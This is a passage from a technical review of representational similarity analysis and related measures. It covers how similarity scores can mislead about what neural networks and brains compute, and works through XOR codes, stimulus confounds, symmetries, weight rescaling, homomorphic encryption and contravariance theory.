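| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |

In every row, the two distances add up to 2, so the correlation between the matrices is −1. This score rates the codes as maximally different, even though a single weighted sum of either code produces XOR for every input.

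The first four rows are the pairs with different XOR values. Both codes place these pairs at a distance of 1, so they match on the distinction that matters for the output. But a correlation measures only variation around the average, and these distances don't vary, so the score depends entirely on the last two rows. In those rows, XOR is the same for both inputs, and each code keeps a different irrelevant distinction.

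The correlation is exactly −1 only if the researcher shows each input once. If the researcher shows many random inputs, a quarter of the pairs have identical values for X and Y, and both codes put these pairs at distance 0. The correlation then rises to −1/7, or about −0.14. Linear CKA is 0.2 in either case, because the codes share the XOR direction. A researcher would not guess from any of these scores that the two systems compute the same thing.

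### Experiments with trained networks

Hermann and Lampinen found both effects in their 2020 experiments with an easy feature and a hard one based on XOR. They trained some networks to predict a single label that the easy feature always matched, so that these networks relied on the easy feature. For others, the easy feature matched the label only at chance level, so they relied on the hard one. A third group learned to report both features. They compared the last hidden layers using correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns), with five training runs for each condition.

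The networks that output both features closely resembled those that relied on the easy one. Similarity was also much higher among networks that relied on the easy feature than among networks that had to use the hard one. This difference fits Hermann and Lampinen's suggestion that networks find more varied solutions for a nonlinear feature.

They also trained two kinds of image network, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify objects by shape, texture or colour. RSA worked better here. Networks trained on the same task had much more similar representations than networks trained on different tasks, and the architecture and layer made little difference by comparison. A researcher could have used these scores to tell which networks had learned the same task.

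The absolute scores were harder to interpret. Pairs of networks trained on shape had an average similarity of 0.624, while pairs trained on texture, the harder task, averaged 0.408. Pairs of untrained networks averaged 0.619, so they looked more alike than networks that had learned to recognise textures. Networks trained on one task also looked more like untrained networks than like networks trained on another task.

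That last result may follow from how training changes the features. Hermann and Lampinen found that training made the relevant feature easier to decode and the others harder, though they could still be decoded. Suppose an untrained network gives three independent features a variance of 1 each, and training raises the variance of one to 10. Extended to three features, the formula above gives a score of 0.69 between a trained network and an untrained one, but only 0.21 between two networks trained on different features, because each has amplified a different feature.

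The NeurIPS reviewers of Hermann and Lampinen's paper mainly questioned whether the results would transfer to realistic settings such as ImageNet and objected that the study didn't control how difficult the features were. Later experiments addressed the concern about difficulty, but they also used small networks and invented tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained multilayer perceptrons on many pairs of features of graded difficulty, with five networks for each pair, and compared the networks using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. The similarity scores did not match what the networks computed. If they had, networks trained on the same pair would have been the most similar, followed by networks with one feature in common. But two networks that both computed sums modulo 2, for example, were less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only simple linear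 features. Cosine distance and rank correlation gave similar results.

The 2025 perspective, which also used five networks for each set of features, separates the two effects more clearly. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on the easy one alone, and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. Lampinen and colleagues also trained some networks on several hard tasks and others on several easy tasks that used the same input units. The hard-task networks resembled the easy-task networks more than they resembled other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

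Lampinen and colleagues explain this by the variety of ways to compute a nonlinear feature, which spread its variance over directions that differ from one network to the next. A small calculation shows why this can make an easy-task network the closest match. Suppose each hard-task network has

- a variance of 10 in simple signals about the input, which the easy-task networks also have
- a variance of 2 in the finished answers to the hard tasks
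- a variance of 10 in intermediate steps that no other network shares.

If all these signals are independent, two hard-task networks score (10² + 2²)/(10² + 2² + 10²) ≈ 0.51 against each other. An easy-task network with only the input signals scores 10/√(10² + 2² + 10²) ≈ 0.70 against either. Each network's private steps lower the score, so it drops further when both networks have them. The variances are invented, and the experiments didn't measure how much of each network's activity was private.

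The same result can make a noise ceiling misleading. If the hard-task networks were brains and their similarity to one another set the ceiling, the easy-task networks would exceed it, even though their representations don't solve the hard tasks.

Conwell and colleagues found that very different image networks predict brain activity about equally well by regression, but these effects could also complicate that finding. Lampinen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such networks may compute the same functions but represent the features with different variances. The networks' similarity matrices would then differ, as in the swapped example, for reasons that have little to do with what the networks compute. Like the 2025 conjecture that easy features dominate all the networks, this idea has not been tested on brain data.

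### When different features vary together in the stimuli

In all the bit-string experiments on pairs of features with separate outputs, the features were independent across the stimuli, so the distortion came from the networks' representations. The stimuli can also make RSA misleading. Suppose one system represents only the shape of objects and another only their surface reflectance, and each property has two balanced values. If the two properties correlate at c across the stimuli, the systems' distance matrices correlate at c². When shape and reflectance match for 90 per cent of the objects, c is 0.8, so the systems score 0.64 even though they share no feature, whereas they would score 0 if the properties were independent.

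*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls a high similarity score between systems that use different features a *mimic effect*, and a change in the score from one set of stimuli to another a *modulation effect*. Its four studies progress from a minimal example to brain recordings.

The minimal example uses points on a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them. In the other, it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The researchers drew 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). These clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so the systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated. The researchers then moved the clusters to (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie in the same direction from the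 origin but at different distances. The correlation was then low, although neither system had changed.

In the next study, the researchers trained an image network, VGG-16, to sort photographs into ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. Then they added a single pixel to every photograph, whose position revealed the category, and trained new networks on these images. For some of the new networks, they placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image. For others, the distances between pixels were unrelated or negatively related to the original distances.

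The new networks learned to use only the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and performing near chance without it, whereas the first network ignored it. Yet when the images contained matching pixels, the RSA score between the first network and a pixel network was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower for the other placements, and low for all placements when the images contained no pixel.

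The researchers repeated this with recordings from macaques that had seen 3,200 images from eight categories. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), an area involved in recognising objects. The clue was now a five-by-five-pixel patch, placed to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' brain activity. Networks that relied on the patch matched the RSA score of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The main comparison used only the 28 average distances between pairs of categories, but comparing all the individual images gave similar results.

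Clues in ordinary photographs may not be arranged so conveniently, so Dujmović and colleagues also tested pixel positions chosen without brain data. They used human recordings and images from six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and natural objects. They placed the pixels according to the obvious hierarchy of the categories, with those for living things closer to each other than to those for lifeless objects, and those for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. This alone was enough to match the score of a normally trained network, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

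Colour, texture and outline could all follow a similar hierarchy, since a dog resembles a cat more than an aeroplane in each of them. Experiments by Dujmović and colleagues show that the mistake is possible, because a feature that follows the hierarchy would be enough for a high score. The researchers conclude that the mistake is also probable, but their experiments don't quite establish this, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether such a feature explains any published result. Finding one in natural images would be difficult because there are so many candidates.

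In the mimic effect, a pixel network and a normal network separate the same categories and give the same answers on images with the pixel, so their high RSA score accurately reflects the distinctions they share on these stimuli. Their computations differ only on images where the pixel is absent or gives the wrong category. Comparing their answers on the original test images would also have missed this difference, so one remedy is to choose stimuli that separate the candidate features.

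Making the features independent doesn't correct for their unequal variance. In the two-feature example, the easy and hard features are already independent, and the easy-only system still scores 0.995. A researcher could therefore remove every confound from a set of photographs and still not notice that a system lacks a function.

### When the stimuli have a symmetry

Stimuli can also cause the opposite error, making equivalent systems look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) traces this error to symmetries, which are transformations that leave the distribution of stimuli unchanged. For example, if lines appear equally often at every orientation, rotating them all by the same angle doesn't change the distribution.

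In their simplest case, the inputs lie on a circle and four neurons have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds with the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or with zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions stay evenly spaced if all four turn by the same angle φ. For every φ, a linear readout can recover the input perfectly, although its weights have to turn with the neurons.

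The distances do depend on φ. For four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the similarity of neighbouring inputs is

sin φ · cos φ,

while the similarity of opposite inputs is always zero. When φ is 0, each input activates exactly one neuron, and all four inputs are equally far apart. When φ is 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally. The similarity of neighbours rises to 0.5 and their squared distance falls from 2 to 1, but opposite inputs stay at a distance of 2. Linear CKA between these two arrangements is 0.82, although both contain all the information about the input.

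Whether RSA detects the change depends on the test stimuli. With these four inputs, the matrix has only two distances outside the diagonal, one for neighbours and one for opposites. Any two such matrices have a Pearson correlation of 1, except when φ is 0 and all distances are equal, which leaves the correlation undefined. More finely spaced stimuli can reveal differences that these four do not show. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of stimuli can mask or exaggerate the effect.

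The equivalence holds for any task that respects the symmetry, meaning that turning the input turns the correct answer accordingly. The proof is that turning the representation and its readout together only reorders the errors across stimuli. Since turned stimuli are as common as the originals, the average error doesn't change. Noise in the neurons doesn't affect this result as long as it depends only on their activity. But the similarity matrix stays the same only if turning the stimuli amounts to a rotation or reflection of all the activity patterns, a stricter condition that most nonlinear codes don't meet.

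Unlike the two XOR codes, the circular codes lose nothing, and a researcher could calculate either from the other, but not by a rotation.

The effect becomes weaker with more neurons. If the width of each neuron's response stays fixed and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity of two test inputs varies with φ by at most

(2/n) · tan(π/n).

This is 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. Even with many neurons, as in a brain or a large network, the effect stays noticeable if each neuron responds to a narrow range of inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that training networks of 15 neurons could line the neurons up into four groups, or silence all but four when it penalised activity. As training continued, the arrangement in the grouped networks kept drifting and the similarity matrix drifted with it.

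In a test with images, they trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. In networks with 15 active neurons, an estimate of φ had a correlation of 0.76 with the similarity of two test images but only 0.03 with the reconstruction error. CKA between pairs of networks fell steadily as the difference in φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. So networks that reconstructed the images equally well received very different similarity scores, and most of the variation in the scores came from differences in φ, which had no effect on performance.

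The evidence from large image models is more limited. In ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2, the similarity matrix for rotated versions of an image changed when the researchers started the rotation at a different angle. But these models learned from photographs, in which upright objects are much more common than tilted ones, so the symmetry isn't exact and the starting angle may matter for what the models do. The researchers offer this result only as proof that the matrices of such models can depend on the starting angle.

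### What defenders of RSA can reply

Neither group of critics rejects RSA. Dujmović and colleagues call their results "not an indictment of RSA per se" and object to the conclusions researchers draw from it. As an example, they quote a 2015 statement by Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of RSA, that image networks learn representations "highly similar" to those in IT. They add that many researchers use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar patterns of distances, and ask them to state this narrower claim explicitly. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that a matrix that changes with φ can be useful, for instance for finding out whether each neuron responds to one thing or to a mixture.

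There is also a philosophical defence, holism, on which a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. Two systems with the same pattern of distances then represent the stimuli in the same way by definition, whatever features of the input they use. A network that recognises categories from a single pixel would share the brain's representation of them if its distances matched, at least on those images. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the pattern of distances changes with the stimuli, so even a holist can't infer a general similarity from one set. They also think that accepting holism means giving up on what psychologists and neuroscientists usually want to know, such as whether vision relies on shape or reflectance.

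Another defence of RSA is that it ignores rotations of a layer's activity, which the next layer can compensate for by rotating its weights. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen similarly argued for comparing distances because these leave out how information happens to be spread across individual neurons. But the next layer can also compensate for a change of scale, as the readout in the two-feature example does, and RSA treats that change as a major difference even though it does not affect the output either. The defence is stronger for noisy systems, where a small signal leads to more errors, and for systems that are still learning.

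RSA is more reliable when researchers compare a system with explicit hypotheses instead of another complex system. Dujmović and colleagues recommend constructing a matrix of the distances that each hypothesis predicts, for example that differences in brightness determine the response. In the two-feature example, a researcher could construct one matrix for the easy feature and one for the hard feature, with a 1 for each pair of stimuli that differ in that feature and a 0 for the rest. The hard feature's matrix correlates with the system's distances at only 0.10. But a regression that predicts the distances from both matrices shows the hard feature's contribution clearly, with weights of exactly 200 for the easy feature and 20 for the hard one. As with a probe, the researcher first has to think of the hard feature, and that feature must vary across the stimuli independently of the easy one.

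## How far can representation and computation come apart?

Two systems can compute the same function with very different feature variances, as the RSA example with the swapped system showed. In a simple network, a researcher can deliberately make this difference as large as they like.

### Rescaling a hidden direction

A two-layer linear network has one hidden layer, and both its hidden units and its outputs are plain weighted sums. Suppose an input feature f with variance 1 reaches the hidden layer with strength a, and the readout multiplies it by b. The output is then abf, and the feature's variance in the hidden layer is a². Now multiply a by any non-zero number g, and b by 1/g:

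(b/g)·(ga)·f = abf.

The output is the same for every input, but the variance in the hidden layer is now g²a².

In the two-feature example, *e* and *h* can serve as the inputs, since a linear network could not compute a sum modulo 2. Rescaling the direction of *h* by g gives the hard feature a variance of 5g² and a share of 5g²/(95 + 5g²), which is 84 per cent for g = 10 and 0.05 per cent for g = 0.1. Rescaling *h* by √10 and *e* by 1/√10 produces the swapped system, which had an RSA score of 0.20 against the original. The three ignored directions can have any variance, because the readout gives them no weight and so needs no adjustment.

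The same holds for a whole layer. If W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, then

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

for every invertible matrix Q, so the hidden activity can be stretched, rotated and mixed while the outputs stay the same.

Nonlinear networks allow less freedom. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit doubles its output, and halving the weights out of it restores the network's original function. This rescaling works only on individual units and only for positive g, so it leaves the variance shares unchanged when every unit mixes the features in the same proportions, as in the eight-unit example.

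### Which representations can a solution have?

Rescaling shows that many representations are possible, but a network might still settle on a particular kind. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights with which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible error on its training data. They divide the input into directions that the task needs, directions that vary in the data but don't matter, and directions that never vary in the data. They then distinguish four types of solution, each with its own requirement:

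| Solution | Requirement | Effect on the hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Lowest error on the training data | Almost any pattern, if it keeps the relevant information |
| Least-squares | Also the smallest overall input-output map | The same freedom as above on the training data |
| Minimum representation-norm | Smallest hidden activity and readout weights | Only relevant information, with one possible similarity matrix |
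| Minimum weight-norm | Smallest weights in both layers | Only relevant information, with one possible similarity matrix |

"Smallest" refers to the sum of squares. The last two types still allow rotations and reflections of the activity, which leave similarities between stimuli unchanged. Braun and colleagues call the representations in these two types *task-specific*, because the training data alone determine the similarity matrix. Representations in the first two types are *task-agnostic*, because the matrix also depends on which of the possible weights the network has.

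One demonstration used a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy. With suitably chosen weights, a general linear solution could arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still answered correctly. In the minimum representation-norm solution, the similarity matrix followed the hierarchy. In the minimum weight-norm solution, it reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs.

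Braun and colleagues then varied the weights at random among solutions of one type and used regression to predict one network's hidden representation from another's. The average R² differed only slightly between pairs of networks that computed the same function and pairs that didn't. The type of solution mattered more. Least-squares solutions predicted other networks best, even networks with a different function, because their hidden layers also carried information that their own task didn't need. Among networks that computed the same function, R² was lowest when a task-specific representation was used to predict a task-agnostic one, because the task-specific representation lacks the directions that are irrelevant to the task.

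RSA scores involving a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably as the weights drifted. Scores between task-specific networks were stable, but a minimum representation-norm solution and a minimum weight-norm solution did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start of the drift soon failed, even though the networks' outputs never changed. Neuroscientists have observed similar drift in the neural activity of animals whose behaviour is stable, and these simulations show that such drift need not mean the function has changed.

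### Noise in the weights restricts the choice

Braun and colleagues asked what advantage task-specific representations could have. The advantage can't be better generalization, because they proved that a network with a task-agnostic representation can reach the lowest possible error on a second dataset. It can't be robustness to noisy inputs either, because adding noise ξ to the input f produces an output error of abξ, which depends only on the product of the two layers' weights, a and b, and not on their individual values.

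Noise in the weights has a different effect. Let small independent errors α and β, each with variance σ², disturb the two weights. The output becomes

(b + β)(a + α)f = abf + bαf + aβf + αβf,

and the average squared error is σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴. If the output has to equal f, so that ab = 1, the error is smallest when a = b = 1. The factor a² + b² is then 2. It is 5.2 for a feature with a hidden variance of 5, and about 50 for one with a variance of 50. Ignored activity also becomes costly. A direction with variance 15 and a readout weight of zero does no harm until an error β gives it some weight, which adds 15σ² on average. A network that has to tolerate such errors should therefore drop irrelevant activity and balance its two layers.

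When inputs have equal variance, a feature's hidden variance does indicate its importance in the minimum weight-norm solution. For an output sf, this solution has a = b = √s, so the feature's hidden variance is s. Variance is therefore proportional to the strength of a feature's effect on the output, and features with equal effects have equal variance. Ordinary training can also reach this solution. In the one-unit network that learned a relation of strength s, a and b started equal and small, so they stayed equal and both ended at √s.

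The networks of Lampinen and colleagues represented their two features with unequal variance, but this doesn't contradict the theory, because a linear network can't compute the hard feature. The theory shows that variance can be a good guide to importance under specific conditions, and that a network can produce correct outputs without meeting them.

Braun and colleagues showed that hidden activity in nonlinear networks can also change while the predictions stay the same. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. They also rescaled units, duplicated units and added units that have no effect on the output, all of which leave the network's function exactly the same. All three changes made the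 networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, but duplicating units increased sensitivity less because the duplicates' errors partly average out.

### Computing with encrypted features

A linear probe can still decode a feature after rescaling, but encryption can prevent this. Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption*, which allows computation on data without decrypting them, as an extreme case of the gap between representation and computation.

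A particularly simple scheme comes from van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, one picks a small random integer r and a large random integer q and calculates

c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt c, one finds its remainder relative to the nearest multiple of p and checks whether that remainder is odd:

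m = (c mod p) mod 2.

With p = 101, two possible encryptions of 1 are

- 712 = 1 + 2·2 + 101·7, with remainder 5
- 512 = 1 + 2·3 + 101·5, with remainder 7.

Their sum is 1,224, which has an even remainder, 12, so it decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits. Their product is 364,544, which has an odd remainder, 35, so it decrypts to 1, the AND of the two bits. Neither the addition nor the multiplication uses the key. Addition works because the bits, the noise terms and the multiples of p add up separately. Multiplication works because everything in the product except m₁m₂ is even or a multiple of p. XOR and AND, with a constant 1, are enough to build any function of bits.

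Computing the hard feature requires only addition. Suppose W, X and Z are 1, encrypted as 712, 512 and 312, and Y is 0, encrypted as 206. The four encrypted numbers add up to 1,742, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 101. The remainder is odd, so the sum of the bits modulo 2 is 1. A system could do the addition without ever forming W, X, Y, Z or the answer in readable form.

The usual analyses would find almost no trace of the bit m in these numbers. If q is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 999, the encrypted numbers have a variance of about 850 million. The bit contributes 0.25 to this, so its R² is about 3 in 10 billion, and a linear probe would do barely better than guessing. Yet the bit is easy to change. Adding 1 to 712 gives 713, which has remainder 6 and decrypts to 0.

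The scheme works only while the noise is small enough to keep m + 2r below p/2 in absolute value, which is 50.5 here. Multiplying 512 by 312 exceeds this limit. Their remainders are 7 and 9, so the product is 63 above a multiple of 101. Decryption uses the nearest multiple, which is the next one up, so the remainder becomes −38 and the result decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Adding k encrypted numbers increases the noise by at most a factor of k, but multiplying d of them raises noise of size B to about Bᵈ.

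A larger key allows more multiplications but requires much longer encrypted numbers. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest noise of λ bits, a key of about λ² bits and encrypted numbers of about λ⁵ bits, where λ sets the level of security. Ignoring logarithmic factors, encrypting one bit at λ = 100 takes about ten billion bits. To compute without a fixed limit, they use Gentry's *bootstrapping*, which runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data with an encrypted copy of the key. The result is a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise. They first had to simplify the decryption procedure to fit it within the noise limit.

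This case proves that a system can compute with features without representing them in a readable format. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the same is true of compositional computation, such as combining the meanings of words, because an encrypted system can combine parts systematically even though those parts aren't visible in its activity.

The homomorphic encryption example doesn't show that trained networks hide features in this way. Cryptographers designed the scheme to make data unreadable, which is not a goal of ordinary training. If a network outputs the hard feature through a linear readout, the answer must be linearly readable in its last hidden layer, so encryption could only hide earlier steps. The network's weights would then have to contain the key or something equivalent. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, and suggest that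 similar practical limits may lead brains and networks to use simpler formats.

### Information that only some observers can use

An encrypted number contains its bit in full, since anyone with the key can read it. Whether the bit counts as present in the representation therefore depends on what the observer is able to calculate. *Usable information* makes this dependence explicit. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use it to relate what systems compute to what they represent. For a representation Z, a target Y and a family V of permitted predictors, it is

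I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

The first term is the smallest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve without Z as input, and the second is the smallest with Z as input. For the encrypted bits, the usable information is almost zero when V contains only linear predictors, but rises to one bit if V includes predictors that compute remainders after division by 101.

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations *functionally similar* for a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks, and *representationally similar* if the same is true of information about the input. Representational similarity in this sense is not the same as a high RSA score. It implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input, but functional similarity for a task does not imply representational similarity.

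The two codes for XOR are functionally similar for that task but not representationally similar. If all four inputs are equally likely, both codes contain the one bit of information needed for XOR. But each code merges two inputs that the other distinguishes. This affects half of all inputs, so each code has half a bit of information about the input that the other lacks. By contrast, the original and swapped two-feature systems are representationally similar, because either can be calculated from the other.

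RSA still gives that pair a low score because it effectively limits the predictors that can map one representation to the other. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks, measuring how well one layer could reconstruct the other using only rotations and a single change of scale. In plain multilayer networks, this restricted score agreed closely with CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (R² = 0.91). A low score on either measure may therefore mean only that no rotation turns one representation into the other, though a more flexible linear map might.

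They also tested whether representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They trained a small map to feed one network's activity into another's output layers. When the reconstruction score was close to 1, the connected network almost always kept at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low reconstruction scores also kept that much.

However, the guarantee applies only to perfect reconstruction, and the score is a share of variance. Almudévar and Ortega take the lower of the scores for the two directions, which is still 0.95 between the two-feature system and a copy that lacks the hard feature. Two systems may therefore get a near-perfect score even if one lacks a function the other has. The experiments compared only supervised image networks of the same general type, so they did not test transformers.

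### Must good solutions to hard tasks agree?

Everything so far concerns what is possible, but the systems people train might be much more alike, especially if a task leaves few ways to solve it. Cao and Yamins (2024) call this the *contravariance principle*, which states that harder tasks have a smaller range of solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems about networks with ReLU or similar units.

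Two layers are *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other without losing information, and *strongly aligned* if their individual units match one by one, apart from order and scale. Linear regression tests for weak alignment, which seems to let the layers differ much more than strong alignment does. The main result is that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment of the units the task uses.

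Each ReLU has a kink where its weighted sum crosses zero. Suppose a unit in one network bends at x₁ = 0, while its counterpart in another network bends along x₁ + x₂ = 0. A linear map can stretch and mix the two networks' activity, but it can't move a kink, so the next layers would no longer match. If they do match, the units must bend in the same places.

How much this guarantees depends on the task. If a layer has d units and every good solution has to use at least m of them, then

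share of matching units ≥ m/d.

When a task needs 60 of 64 units, 94 per cent of the units are guaranteed to match, but the guarantee falls to 9 per cent when the task needs only six. Another theorem shows that if two networks match at the last layer, the match extends backwards through the earlier layers.

The theorems rely on several assumptions:

- *Used units.* The task's inputs have to take a unit across its kink, and the next layer has to respond to the unit.
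- *Minimality.* For the backward step, the layers must not contain redundant units.
- *Genericity.* The weights must not fall into a small set of exceptional cases. A random choice of weights would have probability zero of hitting this set, but training does not choose weights at random.

Yamins and Nayebi regard minimality and the effect of training on genericity as open questions. They argue that large networks may be closer to minimal than their parameter counts suggest, because larger language models keep improving, so they must be using much of the extra capacity. The networks in the main representation-bias experiment were far from minimal. One ReLU can pass on the easy bit and four can compute the hard feature, so the task needs at most five of the 256 units in the first layer. The agreement that the theorem guarantees is therefore at most 2 per cent.

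The two XOR codes don't contradict the theory, because the two small networks that use them compute different functions once inputs vary continuously. In ReLU form, one can compute ReLU(X + Y) − 2·ReLU(X + Y − 1), and the other ReLU(X − Y) + ReLU(Y − X). They agree on all four XOR inputs, but at X = Y = 0.5 the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The proof compares kinks in the functions, which show up only over a continuous range of inputs. The theory therefore appears to have little bearing on tasks with only a few separate inputs, such as short bit strings.

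Real networks also match only approximately at the output. Yamins and Nayebi give a bound for this case, in which the error can grow by some factor at each layer going back from the output. With invented but modest values (a factor of 3 in each of four layers, 64 units and a required accuracy of 0.9), the output error must be below about 0.01 before the bound guarantees anything. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the growth factors for standard architectures. For transformers, they find that the theory predicts matching units inside the attention and feedforward parts, but not in the stream that carries information from layer to layer.

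### RSA after removing irrelevant structure

Two networks can have different similarity matrices even when every unit in one has a match in the other. Suppose we replace one network's unit for the hard feature with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original readout weight. The output stays the same and a linear map can still match the two networks exactly, but the hard feature now contributes ten times as much to every squared distance, as if its variance had risen from 5 to 50.

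Yamins and Nayebi show that a similarity matrix can be split into the sum of a core, which reflects the geometry the task requires, and a remainder, which comes from copies and other irrelevant structure. The same kind of alignment theorem holds for the core as for the individual units. The remainder can be so large that the raw matrices of two functionally equivalent networks look unrelated.

Their remedy is *canonicalization*, which converts each representation to a standard form without the irrelevant part before comparing the matrices. In the example, a suitable procedure would have to merge the ten copies into one. Yamins and Nayebi describe several possible procedures and prove that canonicalized RSA is positively related to ridge regression.

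Applying this to brains will be difficult. An electrode array records only some of the neurons in an area, and oversampling one kind of neuron affects the matrix in the same way as adding copies of it. A researcher who finds two different matrices can't tell from them whether the difference comes from the brains or the sampling.

The theory also predicts that ridge regression will track behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA among networks that perform well. A 2024 comparison by Bo and colleagues found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the comparison's many random, poorly performing networks, which their theory doesn't cover. Nobody has tested the prediction on well-performing networks alone.

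### Recurrent networks that avoid the usual solution

Recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself over time, can be used to test whether networks agree because of the task. Networks trained on the same simple task often learn effectively the same solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for other solutions by training new networks with a penalty on activity that could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity. The penalty excluded the activity that directly produces the output, since all successful networks must share it.

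Qian and Pehlevan penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the original's, because a network could otherwise have kept a copy of the usual solution and hidden it under irrelevant activity. For example, if the original has only the easy and hard directions of the two-feature system, with variances 50 and 5, and a new network adds one ignored direction with variance 500, CKA between them falls from 1 to √2,525/√(2,525 + 500²) ≈ 0.10, although the new network still contains the entire original. The original would predict very little of the new network's activity, but the new network would predict the original perfectly.

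They used three tasks:

- *Context-dependent integration*: add up one of two noisy signals, depending on a cue.
- *Three-bit flip-flop*: remember the direction of the last pulse on each of three channels.
- *MemoryPro*: remember an angle and report it after a delay.

On the integration task, all the ordinary networks found the usual solution of storing the running total as a stable position along a line in activity space, whatever their random start and initial weight scale. On the other tasks, ordinary networks stored the three bits as the corners of a cube and the angle as a position on a ring. The penalised networks instead used oscillating activity. In MemoryPro, for example, the direction that encoded the angle rotated during the delay. In the integration task, a linear decoder read the current context less accurately from the penalised networks than from the ordinary ones, and a nonlinear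 decoder recovered much of the difference.

Ordinary networks were usually more accurate than penalised ones under the conditions used in training. A penalised network did better in some harder conditions, such as when it had to remember the angle for a long time amid strong noise. The solutions therefore differ in function as well as appearance, and they are not perfect substitutes for one another.

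Qian and Pehlevan show that these tasks permit other good solutions, so the usual training method must be part of why ordinary networks agree. A supporter of contravariance could reply that the tasks are too easy to force agreement. Qian and Pehlevan suggest testing whether more demanding combinations of tasks permit fewer good solutions.

### Why do separately trained systems converge?

If so many representations are possible, the similarities that researchers find between networks, and between networks and brains, need an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for similar brain scores, shared easy features and real constraints on what a learning system can represent, and both apply here too.

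Yamins and Nayebi argue that if networks and brains merely shared some features, this would not explain why the shared part is large, why layers of a network match brain areas in order, or why networks that do better at their tasks also tend to predict the brain better. The size of the shared part is a weak objection, since easy features would look large in any measure based on variance. The link with performance is a stronger one, because if every training objective produces the same easy features, better networks should have little advantage in predicting the brain. But Conwell and colleagues found that very different image networks predicted the brain about equally well, so this advantage may be small among good networks.

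The evidence on task difficulty also conflicts. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks. Canonicalized RSA might remove some of that difference, but no standard form could make codes like the two for XOR match.

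"Real constraints" also covers several possibilities with different consequences. If the task forces agreement, a brain and a network that solve it equally well should share much of their algorithm. If agreement comes from the need to tolerate noisy weights or save energy, it should extend to brains that have similar limits. If it comes from gradient descent, two artificial networks may agree for a reason that doesn't apply to a brain. This last possibility overlaps with the first explanation, because gradient descent's tendency to learn simple features early is a constraint that makes networks share them.

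Most of the evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. For example, networks trained on images show some similarity to networks trained on text, which Huh and colleagues attribute to the common reality behind both kinds of data. The similarity could also arise because both kinds of data share features that are easy to learn. Qian and Pehlevan's experiment is more informative because it shows that ordinary training narrows the range of solutions more than the tasks require, at least for three simple tasks.

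Researchers could test this more directly by training pairs of networks on continuous versions of easy and hard tasks, then reducing the number of units towards the minimum each task needs. Contravariance theory predicts that the units computing the hard features would match more closely across networks as the networks shrink. If shared easy features explain most of the observed convergence, the networks would still agree on those features but compute the hard ones differently.

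## Can better measures or causal experiments correct the inferences?

If large signals count for too much, researchers can rescale all signals to the same size before comparing two systems. They can also change the activity directly and see how this affects the output.

### Whitening and canonical correlation

**Whitening** rotates the activity onto its principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Unlike rescaling single units, it works even when every unit mixes the features in the same proportions, because it rotates first. In the two-feature example, all five directions end up with a variance of 1. The original system then differs by at most a rotation from the swapped system, which has variance 5 for the easy feature and 50 for the hard one.

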